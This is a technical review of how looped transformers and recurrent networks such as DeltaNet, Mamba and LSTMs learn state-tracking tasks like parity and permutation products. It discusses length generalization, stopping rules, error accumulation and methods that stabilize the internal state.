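In Liu and colleagues' tree network, each layer attends to a position a different fixed distance back. A looped block can't do this, because the same weights have to work at every level of the tree. Merrill and Sabharwal's block marks positions as active instead. All positions start active. In each repetition, every second active position takes in the result from the active position before it, which then becomes inactive. The block therefore always attends to the nearest active position to the left, which is one place back at first, then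 two, then four.

In the string 1011, for example, positions 2 and 4 are still active after the first repetition, and only position 4 after the second.

Most lengths are not powers of two, so some stretches have no partner. A string of 100 symbols splits into stretches of 64, 32 and 4. A marker at the end of the string collects each stretch when the position holding it becomes inactive and combines the stretches in the right order.

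This scheme requires attention to pick out one active position among all the earlier ones, however long the string is. The proof assumes that attention gives all its weight to the positions with the highest score, which ordinary attention can only approximate.

To identify every second active position, the block must also work out whether the number of active positions so far is even or odd. This is the parity problem again, with counts as large as n. The construction avoids a lookup table for these counts by using attention to divide. It tests whether a position's number is even by looking for a position exactly half as far along. It then looks up the remainder for a count at the position whose number equals that count. The division takes seven of the block's eight layers.

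The logarithmic scheme therefore depends on operations that transformers often fail to learn in a way that works at new lengths. Mozer and colleagues point out that the proof shows such a network can be constructed but doesn't show that training will find it.

### What training finds

Merrill and Sabharwal also trained transformers without loops, with 6 to 24 layers, on 100 million sequences of up to 1,024 permutations from the group A5. They recorded the last position at which each network still reached 95% accuracy. Each doubling of that position required about 4.8 more layers. Their construction for networks without shared weights needs four layers per doubling, so the trained networks may have used something like the tree. But training covered all these lengths, so the experiment did not measure length generalization.

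Looped transformers behaved differently in the running-product experiments of Zhang, Hu and colleagues. In every network that learned the task on S4 or A5, each loop extended the correct part of the output, starting from the left, by a roughly constant number of positions. The training schedule determined that number. The table shows the results for small networks trained on S4 with sequences of up to 32 symbols.

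| Loops for n symbols in training | Loops at n = 32 | Positions per loop needed at n = 32 | Positions per loop measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2n | 64 | 0.5 | 0.51 |
| n | 32 | 1 | 1.00 |
| n/2 | 16 | 2 | 2.00 |
| n/4 | 8 | 4 | 4.00 |
| ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 3 | 8 | 4 | 2.00 |

With the linear schedules, the networks learned to work just fast enough to finish. The logarithmic schedule also produced a linear method rather than a logarithmic one, and it was too slow for the longest training sequences. At two positions per loop, eight loops cover only about half of a 32-symbol sequence, and average accuracy per position was 69%. With 12 loops, accuracy rose to 95%. A network using the tree would have finished in about five loops.

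Two variations gave the same result. Learned position vectors, which could help a network find the right partner for each stretch, did not change the method. Networks that had learned to solve one position per loop roughly doubled their speed when retrained with the logarithmic schedule, but they did not switch to the tree.

The logarithmic schedule also failed on longer inputs. On running parity, all the networks trained with it were perfect at 32 bits but got no 64-bit string entirely right. The schedule allows nine loops at 64 bits, so a linear method would have to solve about seven positions in each loop. These results show which methods training tends to select. Zhang, Hu and colleagues did not show that training could find a faster one in their set-up.

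### When one loop is not one step

Even with one loop per step, a network may not take one step in each loop. *Shared Weights, Selected Computations* (Wu, Hu and Zhang, 2026) tested looped transformers on a graph of ten nodes, with one arrow into and one out of each node. The networks had to find the node reached by following eight arrows from a given start. They had either eight or six loops and were trained only on the final answer.

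The researchers then read out a prediction after every loop, using graphs whose ten nodes form a single cycle. Five of the 12 networks with eight loops moved ahead one node per loop. Two others moved two nodes per loop, reached the answer by the fifth loop and stayed there. Some moved irregularly. Of the five networks with six loops, three moved two nodes per loop, and another moved two nodes per loop at first and one per loop later.

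How far each loop moves also depends on the vectors that enter it. Wu and colleagues froze one trained network and added a small linear map that changed each position's vector before one extra loop. With one map, the extra loop moved one node past the answer in 99.6% of cases, and with another it moved two nodes past in 98.2%. The map treats each position separately, so it can't follow the graph itself, and the frozen block must have made the moves. When the maps were applied repeatedly, accuracy fell to 56.3% for single steps and 23.6% for double steps by the third extra loop.

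### Choosing when to stop

The number of loops needed thus depends on how many positions the network solves in each one. Zhang, Hu and colleagues suggest measuring this speed, v, at the training lengths and then running ⌈n/v⌉ loops on an input of length n. A network that solves two positions per loop needs 24 loops for a sequence of 48 symbols, but the logarithmic schedule would give it only nine. On one such network, the ⌈n/v⌉ rule was almost as accurate as the best loop count they tried.

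When Fan and colleagues did not supply the number of loops, they used the network's confidence to choose it. They ran the network up to a maximum number of loops, calculated the probability of its most likely answer after each one, and selected the loop where that probability was highest. For example, if the most likely parity bit had a probability of 0.70 after one loop, 0.98 after two and 0.60 after three, they would select the second loop.

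Fan and colleagues applied the rule in two ways, choosing one loop count for all test strings of a given length or a separate count for each string. In the examples they plotted, one per task, the shared count gave nearly perfect accuracy. Separate counts worked almost as well for addition, copying, multiplication and listing a string's distinct symbols, but not for parity or for counting ones in binary.

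On the first four tasks, the networks reached the answer and kept it for several more loops, although training did not require this. Stopping slightly late would still give the right answer. On parity and binary counting, the output did not settle, so the stopping point had to be more precise.

The shift-and-XOR program for parity would keep the same answer once the whole string had passed the marker, because only zeros would reach the marker after that. The trained network must therefore have done something else in the extra loops. Its training loss applied only to the output of loop n, so it did not penalize changing the answer in later loops.

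The training target can determine whether a network settles on an answer. Wu and colleagues trained five pairs of networks on the graph task, giving both networks in each pair the same initial weights and inputs but different training targets. Networks trained only on the final answer mostly kept it when run for an extra loop. Those trained to name the next node at every loop moved on to the node after the answer.

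### Parity drifts away from the right loop

Wu and colleagues also trained three networks on parity with strings of 1 to 20 bits and required the answer after n loops. They followed the schedule of Fan and colleagues but left out input injection. On strings of 101 to 500 bits, the three networks averaged 35.3%, 44.0% and 45.1% accuracy after n loops.

The score covers both the parity bit, which the network outputs at a separator after the string, and any padding symbols that follow, so 50% is not an exact baseline for guessing. Still, the networks could clearly no longer give the right answer at loop n.

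Part of the reason was that the loops giving accurate answers slowly moved away from loop n as the strings grew. These loops formed drifting bands in a plot of accuracy against string length and loop number. In two networks the right answer came later, by 0.57 and 1.31 loops per 100 bits, and in the third it came earlier, by 0.96 loops per 100 bits. Between 100 and 500 bits, the total shift was roughly two to five loops.

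The same rates would add up to only about a tenth to a quarter of a loop over the 20 bits of the longest training strings. A network can stop only after a whole loop, so an error this small might never have affected an answer in training.

In the step-by-step solution to parity, each loop adds one bit, so a network that stops one loop early misses a bit. Its answer is then wrong whenever that bit is 1, so accuracy on random strings falls from 100% to 50%. Stopping late is no safer if the output keeps changing after the correct number of loops.

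To correct the timing, Wu and colleagues froze each network and trained a linear map like the ones in the graph experiments, this time on strings of 20 to 40 bits. They applied the same map before every loop except the first.

| Network | Drift per 100 bits, before | Drift per 100 bits, after | Accuracy at 101–500 bits, before | Accuracy at 101–500 bits, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.57 loops late | 0.33 loops early | 35.3% | 55.7% |
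| Second | 1.31 loops late | 1.73 loops late | 44.0% | 45.2% |
| Third | 0.96 loops early | 0.18 loops early | 45.1% | 73.7% |

The map reduced the drift in two of the three networks and increased it in the other. It helped the third network most, but about a quarter of that network's answers were still wrong. On longer strings, between 505 and 1,000 bits, the map lowered the third network's accuracy from 47.6% to 36.4%. Some of the gain on shorter strings may come from the extra training, since the map was trained on strings twice as long as those used for the original network.

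### Too many loops

Many networks get worse when they run for too long, which researchers call overthinking, so adding loops doesn't always help. Zhang, Hu and colleagues saw this in their S4 networks trained with the logarithmic schedule. On inputs of 32 symbols, average accuracy peaked at 97% with 16 loops and fell to 78% with 48. Their S5 networks trained with one loop per symbol kept improving up to 32 loops, where they reached 99%.

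Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (*Loop, Think, & Generalize*, 2026) studied overthinking on a task where the network follows a chain of relations between entities. They did not match the number of loops to the length of the chain, because in many real tasks nobody knows how many steps a problem needs. They trained some networks with a fixed number of loops and others with a number drawn at random between two and eight for each batch.

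After training on chains of up to 12 relations, networks trained with six fixed loops could handle chains of up to 14, and those trained with eight fixed loops or a random number of loops could handle up to 19. All of them needed more loops at test time than in training, but the extra loops eventually stopped helping. In a version of the experiment where networks moved on to longer chains as they mastered shorter ones, a network trained with random loop counts did no better on new lengths with more than about 15 loops.

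Kohli and colleagues measured the gap between the score of the correct answer and that of the highest-scoring wrong answer. The gap grew with each loop up to a peak and then steadily shrank. The peak was lower for longer chains, so the gap could shrink less before the model chose a wrong answer. Training with random loop counts made the decline much slower, but adding the original input again at every loop did not solve the problem.

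The researchers also tested automatic stopping rules. An earlier rule stops when the output probabilities barely change from one loop to the next. It often stopped too soon, because the probabilities could stay nearly the same for a while when confidence was still low. Stopping only when the probabilities were stable and confidence was high worked better.

### When extra loops are safe

*Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers* (Labovich, 2026) analyses overthinking in terms of fixed points, internal states that another loop leaves unchanged. Once a network reaches a correct fixed point, its answer stays correct however many more loops it runs.

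In practice, the fixed point also has to attract nearby states, because rounding errors keep pushing the network slightly off it. Over 50 loops, a small error shrinks to about half a per cent of its original size if each loop multiplies it by 0.9, but grows to more than 100 times that size if each loop multiplies it by 1.1.

The fixed point must also depend on the input. Without input injection, the block applies the same function whatever the input was, so its fixed points are the same for every string of a given length, and the input can only determine which one the network reaches. Labovich proves that these fixed points are almost always isolated from one another, and that the training signal for choosing between them fades exponentially as the number of loops grows. With input injection, the block's function is different for each string, so each string can have its own fixed point.

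Labovich trained single-layer looped transformers on running parity with 32-bit strings and tested them on 512-bit strings. Without input injection, every configuration scored 0% on the long strings. The best networks with input injection solved the task almost completely. Rescaling the internal state after each loop made stable fixed points easier to reach. Parity did not require rescaling, but it improved the best scores on sudoku by 13 percentage points and on chess by 4.5.

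These results come from configurations chosen because they did best on the harder test problems, so they show that training can produce a stable loop, not that it usually does. For example, the parity networks of Fan and colleagues did not settle even with input injection. Labovich treats the stability conditions as necessary but not sufficient. These conditions describe what happens near a fixed point but don't guarantee that the network will reach that point from its starting state.

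## Why do looped transformers still fail on much longer inputs?

Even when a looped transformer has learned a repeatable step and runs enough loops, it can still give wrong answers on inputs several times longer than those in training. The step becomes less reliable as the input grows, and the network rarely recovers from a mistake. Some training methods keep the internal state closer to its form on short inputs, and the most successful of these has kept networks accurate on inputs 16 times the training length.

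### Ten swaps in training, forty in the test

Jung and colleagues trained networks on their ball-swapping task with 2 to 10 swaps and supervised only the final arrangement. Their looped transformers ran as many loops as there were swaps, but nothing forced each loop to carry out exactly one swap. The table shows the percentage of answers with all five balls right, averaged over three training runs.

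| Network | 11–19 swaps | 20–40 swaps | 40–80 swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looped, 1 layer | 90.6 | 4.6 | 0.1 |
| Looped, 4 wider layers | 99.4 | 35.1 | 0.2 |
| Fixed depth, 7 layers | 28.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 or less |
| Fixed depth, 12 wider layers | 38.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 or less |

The one-layer looped network and the seven-layer network used about the same computation in training, and both were perfect on new examples with 2 to 10 swaps. Looping let networks handle more swaps before failing, but they still failed. At 40 to 80 swaps, even the four-layer looped network placed only 22% of the balls correctly, compared with 20% for guessing.

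Adding layers to the looped block helped more than widening it. At 20 to 40 swaps, a block of four narrow layers scored 23.1%, while a single layer four times as wide scored 15.1% despite having more than four times as many parameters.

Extra loops helped only a little. In one two-layer network, running 25% more loops raised accuracy at 20 to 40 swaps from 20.0% to 29.4%, but running three times as many gave only 24.4%. At 40 to 80 swaps, no number of loops brought accuracy above 0.2%, so a shortage of loops is not the main problem.

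The scores also depend on the input format. In the table, each swap is a single token. When Jung and colleagues wrote each swap as a short sentence, the one-layer looped network could not learn the task at all without positional encoding. With a sinusoidal encoding, it was perfect at the training lengths but got 0.3% of answers right at 11 to 19 swaps. Adding the same encoding to the one-token version reduced accuracy from 90.6% to 18.0%. Unfamiliar positions are therefore still a problem for looped transformers, and the best results come from inputs much simpler than ordinary text.

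The researchers also tried numbering the swaps 1, 2, 1, 2 and so on, so that longer inputs contained no new position numbers. With a six-layer block, this gave 27.3% at 20 to 40 swaps, compared with 19.3% without positional encoding, but results from the two setups overlapped across runs. Repeating the numbers 1 to 5 instead gave only 2.9%.

### Two ways of carrying the state

Liang and colleagues ran their two kinds of looped transformer on knowledge-graph chains longer than the 11 relations they had trained on, to find out what goes wrong inside a loop. The first kind works as a register, keeping the current entity at the answer position and overwriting it with the next one on each loop. The second works as a relay, passing the entity from one relation's position to the next.

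The table shows the percentage of correct final answers.

| Relations in the chain | Register network | Relay network |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 100 | 96.9 |
| 19 | 70.3 | 40.6 |
| 29 | 1.6 | 3.1 |

For the relay network, the researchers chose the number of loops that gave the best accuracy at each length, so the two columns are not directly comparable. Both networks failed almost completely before the chains reached three times the length of the longest training chain.

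In both, a vector can contain the right information in a form that the next step can't use. The experiment on the fourteenth relation showed that the register network skips a relation whose vector marks it as "consumed" (already used) instead of "live" (ready for use).

In the relay network, an entity's vector becomes much less useful for computing the next step after several loops. The researchers copied such vectors to the position that was about to supply the next step, then measured the probability that the network gave to the correct result of that step. With newly computed vectors, the average probability peaked at 0.650. With vectors taken from the same position five loops later, it reached only 0.038, even though the output layer could still read the right entity from them in 96.9% of cases. Adding the average difference between the new and old vectors to the old ones raised the probability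 to 0.698.

A relay network therefore has to use each entity soon after computing it. Reading the correct state from a network's vectors doesn't show that the network can still continue from that state.

### Why the steps become unreliable

The register network makes errors on long inputs even at steps it performs well on shorter ones. Liang and colleagues showed this with pairs of chains that shared their first 19 relations, one ending there and the other continuing to 29. On steps 12 to 19, the network found the correct entity 84.0% of the time in the short chains and 5.5% of the time in the long ones.

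Attention reaches only backwards, so the shared relations had the same vectors in both chains. Only the answer position, at the end, could receive information from the extra relations.

The researchers then copied the answer position's vector from the short chain into the long one just before a step. This raised accuracy on steps 12 to 19 from 5.5% to 83.6%, almost matching the short chain's accuracy. Attention to the required relation also rose, from 0.06 to 0.43 in one important attention head. Most of the damage on these steps was therefore in the register. The researchers repaired one step at a time, so the experiment doesn't show that a single repair would fix the rest of the chain.

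It is less clear why the extra relations damage the register. The answer position may give each of them a little attention, and this small disturbance may build up over many loops.

The signal that marks a relation as live also weakens later in the chain. Liang and colleagues measured the distance between the live and consumed vectors along the direction that separated them at the training lengths. This distance stayed near 28 up to the 15th relation, then fell to 16.1 at the 21st and 9.1 at the 23rd. A simple classifier based on the early relations distinguished live relations from those not yet live with about 99% accuracy at positions 13 to 18, but did no better than chance at positions 19 to 25.

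The relay network loses accuracy more gradually. On chains of 29 relations, the average peak probability of the correct entity fell from 0.982 at the fifth step to 0.713 at the sixteenth. Even when the network was confident of the correct entity at one step, its confidence at the next step was lower further along the chain. Running about 20 more loops also weakened entities the network had already computed, lowering the average probability of the correct entity over the first 11 positions from 0.769 to 0.540.

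### How errors add up

A network could still reach the right answer despite occasional errors if it corrected them, but Liang and colleagues found little sign of correction. They followed the register network on 64 new chains of 29 relations, and it made an error on every one, on average around the eighth loop. In 22 of the chains, it later produced a correct entity for some step, but it never stayed correct to the end.

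How each network stores its state helps explain this. The register network overwrites the previous entity, so it can't return to an earlier state. The relay network keeps earlier entities at their own positions, but they have aged by the time it would use them again.

Without correction, small errors add up quickly. Suppose a network has the same probability h of making its first error at each step. It gets the first step right with probability 1 − h, the first two with probability (1 − h)², and all K steps with probability

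(1 − h)^K.

The steps don't have to be independent, because h is the probability of an error given that every earlier step was right.

If the error rate changes from step to step, the probability becomes the product (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)…(1 − h_K). A rising error rate is worse for long inputs and harder to detect on short ones. The table compares a constant rate of 1% with one that starts at 0.02% and rises by 0.02 percentage points at every step, so both average about 1% over the first 100 steps.

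| Steps | Correct with a constant rate | Correct with a rising rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 82% | 96% |
| 50 | 61% | 77% |
| 100 | 37% | 36% |
| 200 | 13% | 2% |

The ball-swapping results don't fit a constant error rate per swap. The one-layer looped network got 90.6% of answers right at 11 to 19 swaps. With a constant error rate and no recovery, it should get about 82% right (0.906²) at 20 to 40 swaps, which is about twice as many on average, but it scored 4.6%. The same calculation predicts about 99% for the four-layer network, but it scored 35.1%. Each swap must have been much more likely to go wrong in the longer inputs.

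The formula gives the chance that every step is right, but the final answer can be right even when some steps are wrong. In parity, for example, a second error cancels the first.

### Strings of up to 1,000 permutations

A test that requires every state to be right fits the formula exactly. *The Lagrangian Brain* (He and Wu, 2026), a paper mainly about how neural circuits might compute, includes such a test on S5. The input symbols were the identity, one swap and one reordering that moves all five objects in a cycle. The networks had to give the running product at every position. They were trained on 10,000 random strings of 1 to 40 symbols, with the correct product supplied at each position. The table shows the percentage of test strings with no errors, averaged over five training runs.

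| Network | 40 symbols | 100 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 6 layers | 14.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Looped transformer, one loop per 8 symbols | 14.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Looped transformer, one loop per symbol | 68.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| LSTM | 99.9 | 99.2 | 93.1 | 85.8 |

At 40 symbols, the looped transformer with one loop per symbol had an average error rate of just under 1% per symbol. If that rate had stayed constant, about 38% of the 100-symbol strings would have been entirely correct, but none were. The LSTM's results fit an almost constant error rate of about 0.016% per symbol, both between 100 and 500 symbols and between 500 and 1,000. Its accuracy on whole strings still fell, but much more slowly than the transformer's.

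This is not a strong test of how far a looped transformer can extrapolate after learning a task, because the networks hadn't fully learned S5 even at 40 symbols. They did worse on parity, where they scored only 14.8% at that length with one loop per symbol. Other looped transformers, including the S5 networks of Zhang, Hu and colleagues, have done much better with different training. He and Wu's results show that one loop per symbol is not enough by itself.

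### Keeping the state at the right size

If each loop changes the state's vectors a little, the changes can add up over a long input and move the vectors far from any seen in training. For example, a vector that grew by 2% per loop would be about 25,000 times as long after 512 loops. *PAR* prevents this growth by rescaling each token's vector after every loop to the size it had after the first loop, but the vector's direction can still drift.

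The method also supplies a target for each loop, so that after loop k the network has to output the state reached after the first k moves. A target for the final answer alone does not specify how far each loop should advance.

To test whether both parts were necessary, the researchers trained a looped language model with half a billion parameters on S5 sequences of up to 16 moves. The table shows each run's extrapolation factor, the multiple of the training length at which accuracy falls halfway to chance. The largest factor the test could measure was 16.

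| Training target | State rescaled? | Extrapolation factor |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer at every loop | Yes | 2.14, 1.99 |
| Final answer at the last loop | No | 1.48 |
| Final answer at the last loop | Yes | Below 4, below 1, 8 |
| State after k moves at loop k | No | 1.81 |
| State after k moves at loop k | Yes | 16, 16, 16 |

Neither part worked reliably alone. With both, all three runs scored 99% to 100% at 256 moves. In a harder version of the task, the model had to place all five objects correctly. Trained on up to 32 moves, it averaged 95.5% at 512 moves over six runs. The same language model trained to write out its states scored 100% at 32 moves but 0.8% at 512.

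These targets require the same intermediate labels as a scratchpad. *PAR* can replace the label for loop k with the model's own answer for the first k moves, since those moves are themselves a shorter problem. With only final-answer labels, the best configuration reached 85% at 256 moves after training on up to 16.

A looped transformer trained this way can still fail when it meets positions it didn't see in training. On the five-object task, some models trained without intermediate labels did well at 256 moves but dropped to chance at 512. Briefly training them with position numbers multiplied by random factors of up to 8 restored their accuracy to as much as 99.7%.

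The results also varied widely in larger models. In language models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, each model's best run scored 100% at 256 moves, but the average scores were 71.7%, 57.8% and 80.7%. The method works best when a task has a clear sequence of intermediate states. On a graph task where the network can explore many paths in parallel, no version reached four times the training depth.

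### Rounding the state and correcting it

Another approach is to round the state after every loop. In *Unlocking Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Transformers via Recursive Latent Space Reasoning*, Altabaa, Chen and colleagues (2025) converted the internal vectors into discrete symbols after each loop, then back into vectors for the next. If a small disturbance doesn't change which symbol scores highest, the conversion removes it completely, so such disturbances can't build up.

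One test used graphs of arithmetic problems modulo 23. Some nodes had given values, and the networks had to compute the others from them, one layer at a time. The networks trained on graphs of up to 32 nodes, with correct values supplied at every loop. An answer counted as correct only if every node was right. Transformers that wrote out their calculations generalized to about 40 nodes. A looped transformer with ordinary continuous vectors did better but slowly lost accuracy on larger graphs, and rounding its state reduced that decline.

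Rounding can't repair a disturbance large enough to select the wrong symbol. Altabaa and colleagues therefore also randomly changed some of the network's intermediate values during training, so that it would learn to correct mistakes. With both methods, the network was nearly perfect on graphs of up to 128 nodes. Correction worked only when the looped block had more layers, presumably because the block had to find the error as well as perform the next step.

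Errors are easier to correct in this task than when tracking an automaton with a single register. Each value in the graph has its own position, and the formula that produced it remains in the input, so the network can recompute it. A register network that has overwritten its last correct state would have to start over. A graph with 128 nodes also needs far fewer than 128 loops, because one loop can solve a whole layer of the graph.

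For S5, He and Wu tried an extreme form of discrete state. Their program recorded which state followed each combination of state and symbol in the training strings, then applied those rules from left to right. It got every 1,000-symbol string right, so the short training strings contained all the necessary transitions, and applying them to exact states caused no drift. But they had built the step-by-step procedure into the program, whereas the looped transformers had to learn it.

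### Training for a range of loop counts

Training can also make a network less sensitive to the exact number of loops. If every 12-symbol input runs for 12 loops, the network can come to depend on the loop count matching the input length. In *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping*, Kuo, Chayti and colleagues (2026) varied the number of loops by up to five in either direction. They trained on binary addition with fewer than 20 digits and tested on 20 to 60 digits.

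With exactly one loop per digit, networks that did equally well at the training lengths differed greatly on longer numbers. Randomly varying the number of loops made the networks perform more alike, improved typical accuracy, and made the answers change less from one loop to the next. Varying the loop count by up to ten kept the networks' performance similar but lowered accuracy again.

Kuo and colleagues also let the network learn which loop counts to train on. This gave the best accuracy and the smallest differences between runs on addition, bracket matching and listing a string's distinct symbols. But they found that learned stopping could also stabilize a computation that gave wrong answers on longer inputs.

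Training a network to hold its answer can interfere with the step it needs to repeat. When *PAR* models had to keep the final state through extra loops, accuracy at 16 times the training length fell below 1% in one experiment. A version also trained with stretched positions averaged 76.9%, but results varied widely between runs. The researchers suggest that the two goals conflict because the same block has to advance the state during the sequence and leave it unchanged afterwards. Training the model to signal when it had finished, and reading the answer at that point, worked better, with an average accuracy of 92.9% at 512 moves.

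## Do networks that read the input one symbol at a time avoid the failure?

Recurrent networks can avoid the failure, but only if their update can represent the automaton's transitions. An LSTM can learn parity from short strings and compute it on much longer ones. Many newer recurrent networks cannot, because they use a simpler update that makes training faster. Small changes to that update can fix this. Recurrent networks are still worse than transformers at recalling specific earlier symbols, and adding attention to help with recall can bring the shortcut back.

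### Recurrence over the string

A looped transformer applies the same block repeatedly to the whole string, whereas a recurrent network applies the same update once per symbol. Each update receives only the current symbol and the previous state, so the network can't average over earlier symbols as attention does.

In an LSTM, each update applies a nonlinear function to the previous state, so the 500th update has to wait for the 499th. Mozer and colleagues point out that tracking a state indefinitely with an arbitrary update rules out processing the whole sequence in parallel during training. State-space models and other linear recurrent networks avoid this cost by restricting the update to

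hₜ = A(xₜ)hₜ₋₁ + B(xₜ),

where the matrix A and the vector B don't depend on the previous state. Two such updates in a row are equivalent to a single update of the same form. The network can therefore combine neighbouring updates in pairs, as in the tree method, and obtain every state in about log₂ T rounds. Training doesn't have to discover this tree, because it is part of how the computer evaluates the formula.

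### Why the sign matters

The simplest linear update has a single number as its state and no B term:

hₜ = a(xₜ)hₜ₋₁, with h₀ = 1.

For parity, a 0 should leave the state unchanged, so a(0) = 1. The table shows the state on a string of ones for three choices of a(1).

| a(1) | After 1 one | 2 ones | 3 ones | 40 ones | 41 ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.0148 | 0.0133 |
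| −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |

If a(1) lies between 0 and 1, the state stays the same or shrinks, but it never alternates. A later layer could learn that 0.0148 means "even" and 0.0133 means "odd", but that would be another lookup table of counts, and rounding eventually makes neighbouring values equal. With a(1) = −1, the state is 1 for even parity and −1 for odd parity at every length. (PaTH attention uses the same product of signs.)

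With a B term, the network could also add 1 to its state for every 1 it reads. *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues* (Grazzi, Siems et al., 2024) points out that this state grows without limit and that a later layer must learn to take the remainder. A recurrent network can therefore learn the same counting shortcut as a transformer.

Mamba, a widely used state-space model, keeps these factors between 0 and 1. *The Expressive Capacity of State Space Models* (2024) proves that a state-space model needs negative or complex factors to recognize parity at every length with finite precision. Grazzi and colleagues extended the result to general matrices, where the eigenvalues play the role of a. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix multiplies a vector whose direction it leaves unchanged or reverses. To recognize parity under the same conditions, at least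 one matrix must have a negative or complex eigenvalue.

Counting modulo 3 takes more than a sign flip. With real eigenvalues, the state of a single layer eventually settles or alternates between two values. Cycling through three values requires something like a rotation by a third of a turn.

### Permutations need more than signs

*The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) identifies a separate limit on state-space models. S4, an early one, applies the same matrix at every step. Mamba's matrices depend on the input but are diagonal, so they multiply each number in the state separately and their product is the same in any order. The paper proves that, with a fixed number of layers, both models stay within TC0, as transformers do, so neither can track S5 at every length unless TC0 equals NC1.

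The researchers also trained networks on A5 and two other groups with 60 elements, and recorded how many layers each network needed to exceed 90% accuracy. On the two groups where the order of multiplication matters, transformers, S4 and Mamba needed more layers as the sequences grew. A simple recurrent network and a linear network in which each input symbol selected a full matrix needed only one layer at every length tested. The researchers trained the networks on each length in turn, so this experiment measured the depth they needed, not length generalization.

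Full matrices require a lot of computation. For a state of 128 numbers, each symbol would need a matrix with 16,384 entries. DeltaNet, another linear recurrent network, instead uses I − βkkᵀ, the same kind of matrix as in PaTH. This matrix is defined by only a direction k and a strength β. In the original design, β lies between 0 and 1. Grazzi and colleagues doubled it, which extends the range of the eigenvalue 1 − β from [0, 1] to [−1, 1] without adding computation.

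For example, with two coordinates and k = (1, −1)/√2, the matrix for β = 1 replaces both coordinates with their average, so (1, 0) and (0, 1) both become (½, ½) and can no longer be distinguished. For β = 2, the matrix swaps the two coordinates, so the vectors remain distinct.

Grazzi and colleagues trained both versions of Mamba and DeltaNet on strings of 3 to 40 symbols and tested them on strings of 40 to 256. The table gives the best score from three runs, where 0 is chance accuracy and 1 is perfect accuracy.

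| Network | Eigenvalues | Parity | Modular arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | 0 to 1 | 0.000 | 0.095 |
| Mamba | −1 to 1 | 1.000 | 0.241 |
| DeltaNet | 0 to 1 | 0.017 | 0.314 |
| DeltaNet | −1 to 1 | 1.000 | 0.971 |

Mamba's low score on modular arithmetic fits the theory, because its matrices are still diagonal and real. The restricted range may also explain why Gated DeltaNet did little better than chance on parity in Pert and colleagues' experiments.

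The extended DeltaNet learned S5 with one layer when every input was a single swap or no change. When the inputs included all 120 permutations, even five layers failed at around the training length of 32. Spreading each permutation over four tokens helped, because the network could then apply four reflections per permutation instead of one. A five-layer network trained on 64 tokens, or 16 permutations, extrapolated well to about 50 permutations.

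### Several reflections per symbol

*DeltaProduct* (Siems, Carstensen and colleagues, 2025) gave the network several reflections for each symbol without splitting the input. With n reflections, one layer can represent any permutation that moves at most n + 1 objects, so S5 should need four reflections.

They trained on sequences of up to 128 permutations from S3, S4, A5 and S5, and tested on up to 512. A one-layer network needed two reflections on S3 and four on S5 to stay reliable beyond the training length. It needed only two on S4 and A5, fewer than the permutation argument suggests. Both groups can also be represented as rotations of a three-dimensional solid, and any such rotation is the product of two reflections.

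The network trained on S4 appears to have found this representation. In one head, both reflections had β near 2, and three dimensions accounted for over 95% of the variation in their directions.

Adding layers was a poor substitute for adding reflections. With one reflection per symbol, the network needed three layers for S3, although the paper proves that two can be enough. It failed on S4 even with five layers.

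### When the state is only sometimes visible

Most of these experiments supply the correct state after every symbol, but text and code usually reveal it only now and then. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (Siems, Grazzi and colleagues, 2026) therefore turned S5 into short Python sessions. The commands rearrange five variables, and an occasional print statement shows part of the result. The networks learned by predicting the next token, as language models do.

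The training sessions had up to 64 commands, with up to eight commands between reveals. The extended DeltaNet, with 280 million parameters, learned the task and extrapolated reliably over five training runs, including to sessions of 128 commands with reveals 16 commands apart. DeltaNet with the original range and a transformer of the same size did not learn to track the state. The transformer's failure is therefore evidence about learning from sparse labels rather than about extrapolation.

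In DeltaNet, one head in layer 12 kept β near 2. When the researchers gradually restricted that head's eigenvalues to the range 0 to 1, accuracy fell sharply. Restricting any other head in the layer the same way made no difference. This is direct causal evidence that the network tracked the state with reflections.

Real code can also hide the state changes themselves. Suppose a program holds three values and swaps the last two with probability one half. It then prints the second value, which has not moved. The third value must therefore also be in its original place, but a linear update that stores a probability for each value and position leaves the third value's entry at ½. If this happens ten times, the entry falls to about 0.001, and with enough repetitions it rounds to zero.

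A nonlinear network could rescale the probabilities after every reveal. The researchers analysed two natural ways of storing the probabilities and found this kind of decay in both. Linear networks may therefore struggle here, but the researchers don't prove that all of them must fail.

### A learned tree

Pert and colleagues keep the nonlinear function but change the order of computation. Their Log-Depth Recurrent Unit learns one operation that combines two vectors into one. It applies this operation to neighbouring pairs of symbols, then to neighbouring pairs of results, until one vector remains. A string of 500 symbols takes nine rounds, and every round uses the same weights.

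After training on strings of up to 40 symbols, the model scored 100% on strings of 41 to 500 symbols in 18 of 21 regular-language tasks, including parity and cycle navigation. The other three tasks used brackets nested up to 6, 8 and 12 levels deep, and it scored between 96.0% and 98.5% on them. Short strings rarely contain some of the combinations that deep nesting requires, and accuracy rose to at least 99.9% when the training strings were longer.

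The tree alone doesn't guarantee success. When the researchers replaced the learned operation with simple addition, the network still solved parity but scored only 32.6% on modular arithmetic. None of the 21 tasks involved S5. The network gives one label for the whole string rather than predicting the next token, which the researchers leave to future work.

In a speed test of small networks, the tree processed sequences faster than an ordinary recurrent network but used more memory and did more arithmetic. DeltaProduct's extra power also takes more computing time, which grows in proportion to the number of reflections.

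### Recall and hybrids

A recurrent network has to fit everything it may need later into a state of fixed size. In *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026), one Gated DeltaNet layer stores about 1 MiB whatever the length of the text, while a standard attention layer stores 512 MiB for 32,000 tokens. The small state saves memory but can't preserve every detail of a long text.

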